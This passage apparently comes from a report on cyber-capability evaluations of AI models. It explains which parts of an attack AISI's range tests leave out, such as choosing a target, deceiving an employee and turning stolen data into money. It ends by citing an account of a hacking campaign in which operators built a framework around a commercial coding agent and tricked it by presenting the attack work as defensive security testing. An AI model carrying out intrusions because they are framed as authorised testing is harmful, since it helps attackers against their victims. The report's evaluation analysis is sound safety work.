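Both kinds of test leave out parts of an attack. The evaluator chooses the target, and in AISI's ranges the agent starts with access to the network, so the scores don't measure the ability to choose a victim or deceive an employee. The tests also end when the agent gets the data or the password, before it would have to use them to make money or cause damage. A human attacker could supply many of these missing parts, but AISI didn't measure how much the models could help one on Zero Energy. *Sovereign by necessity* describes a hacking campaign in which the operators built their own framework around a commercial coding agent and deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive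 security testing.
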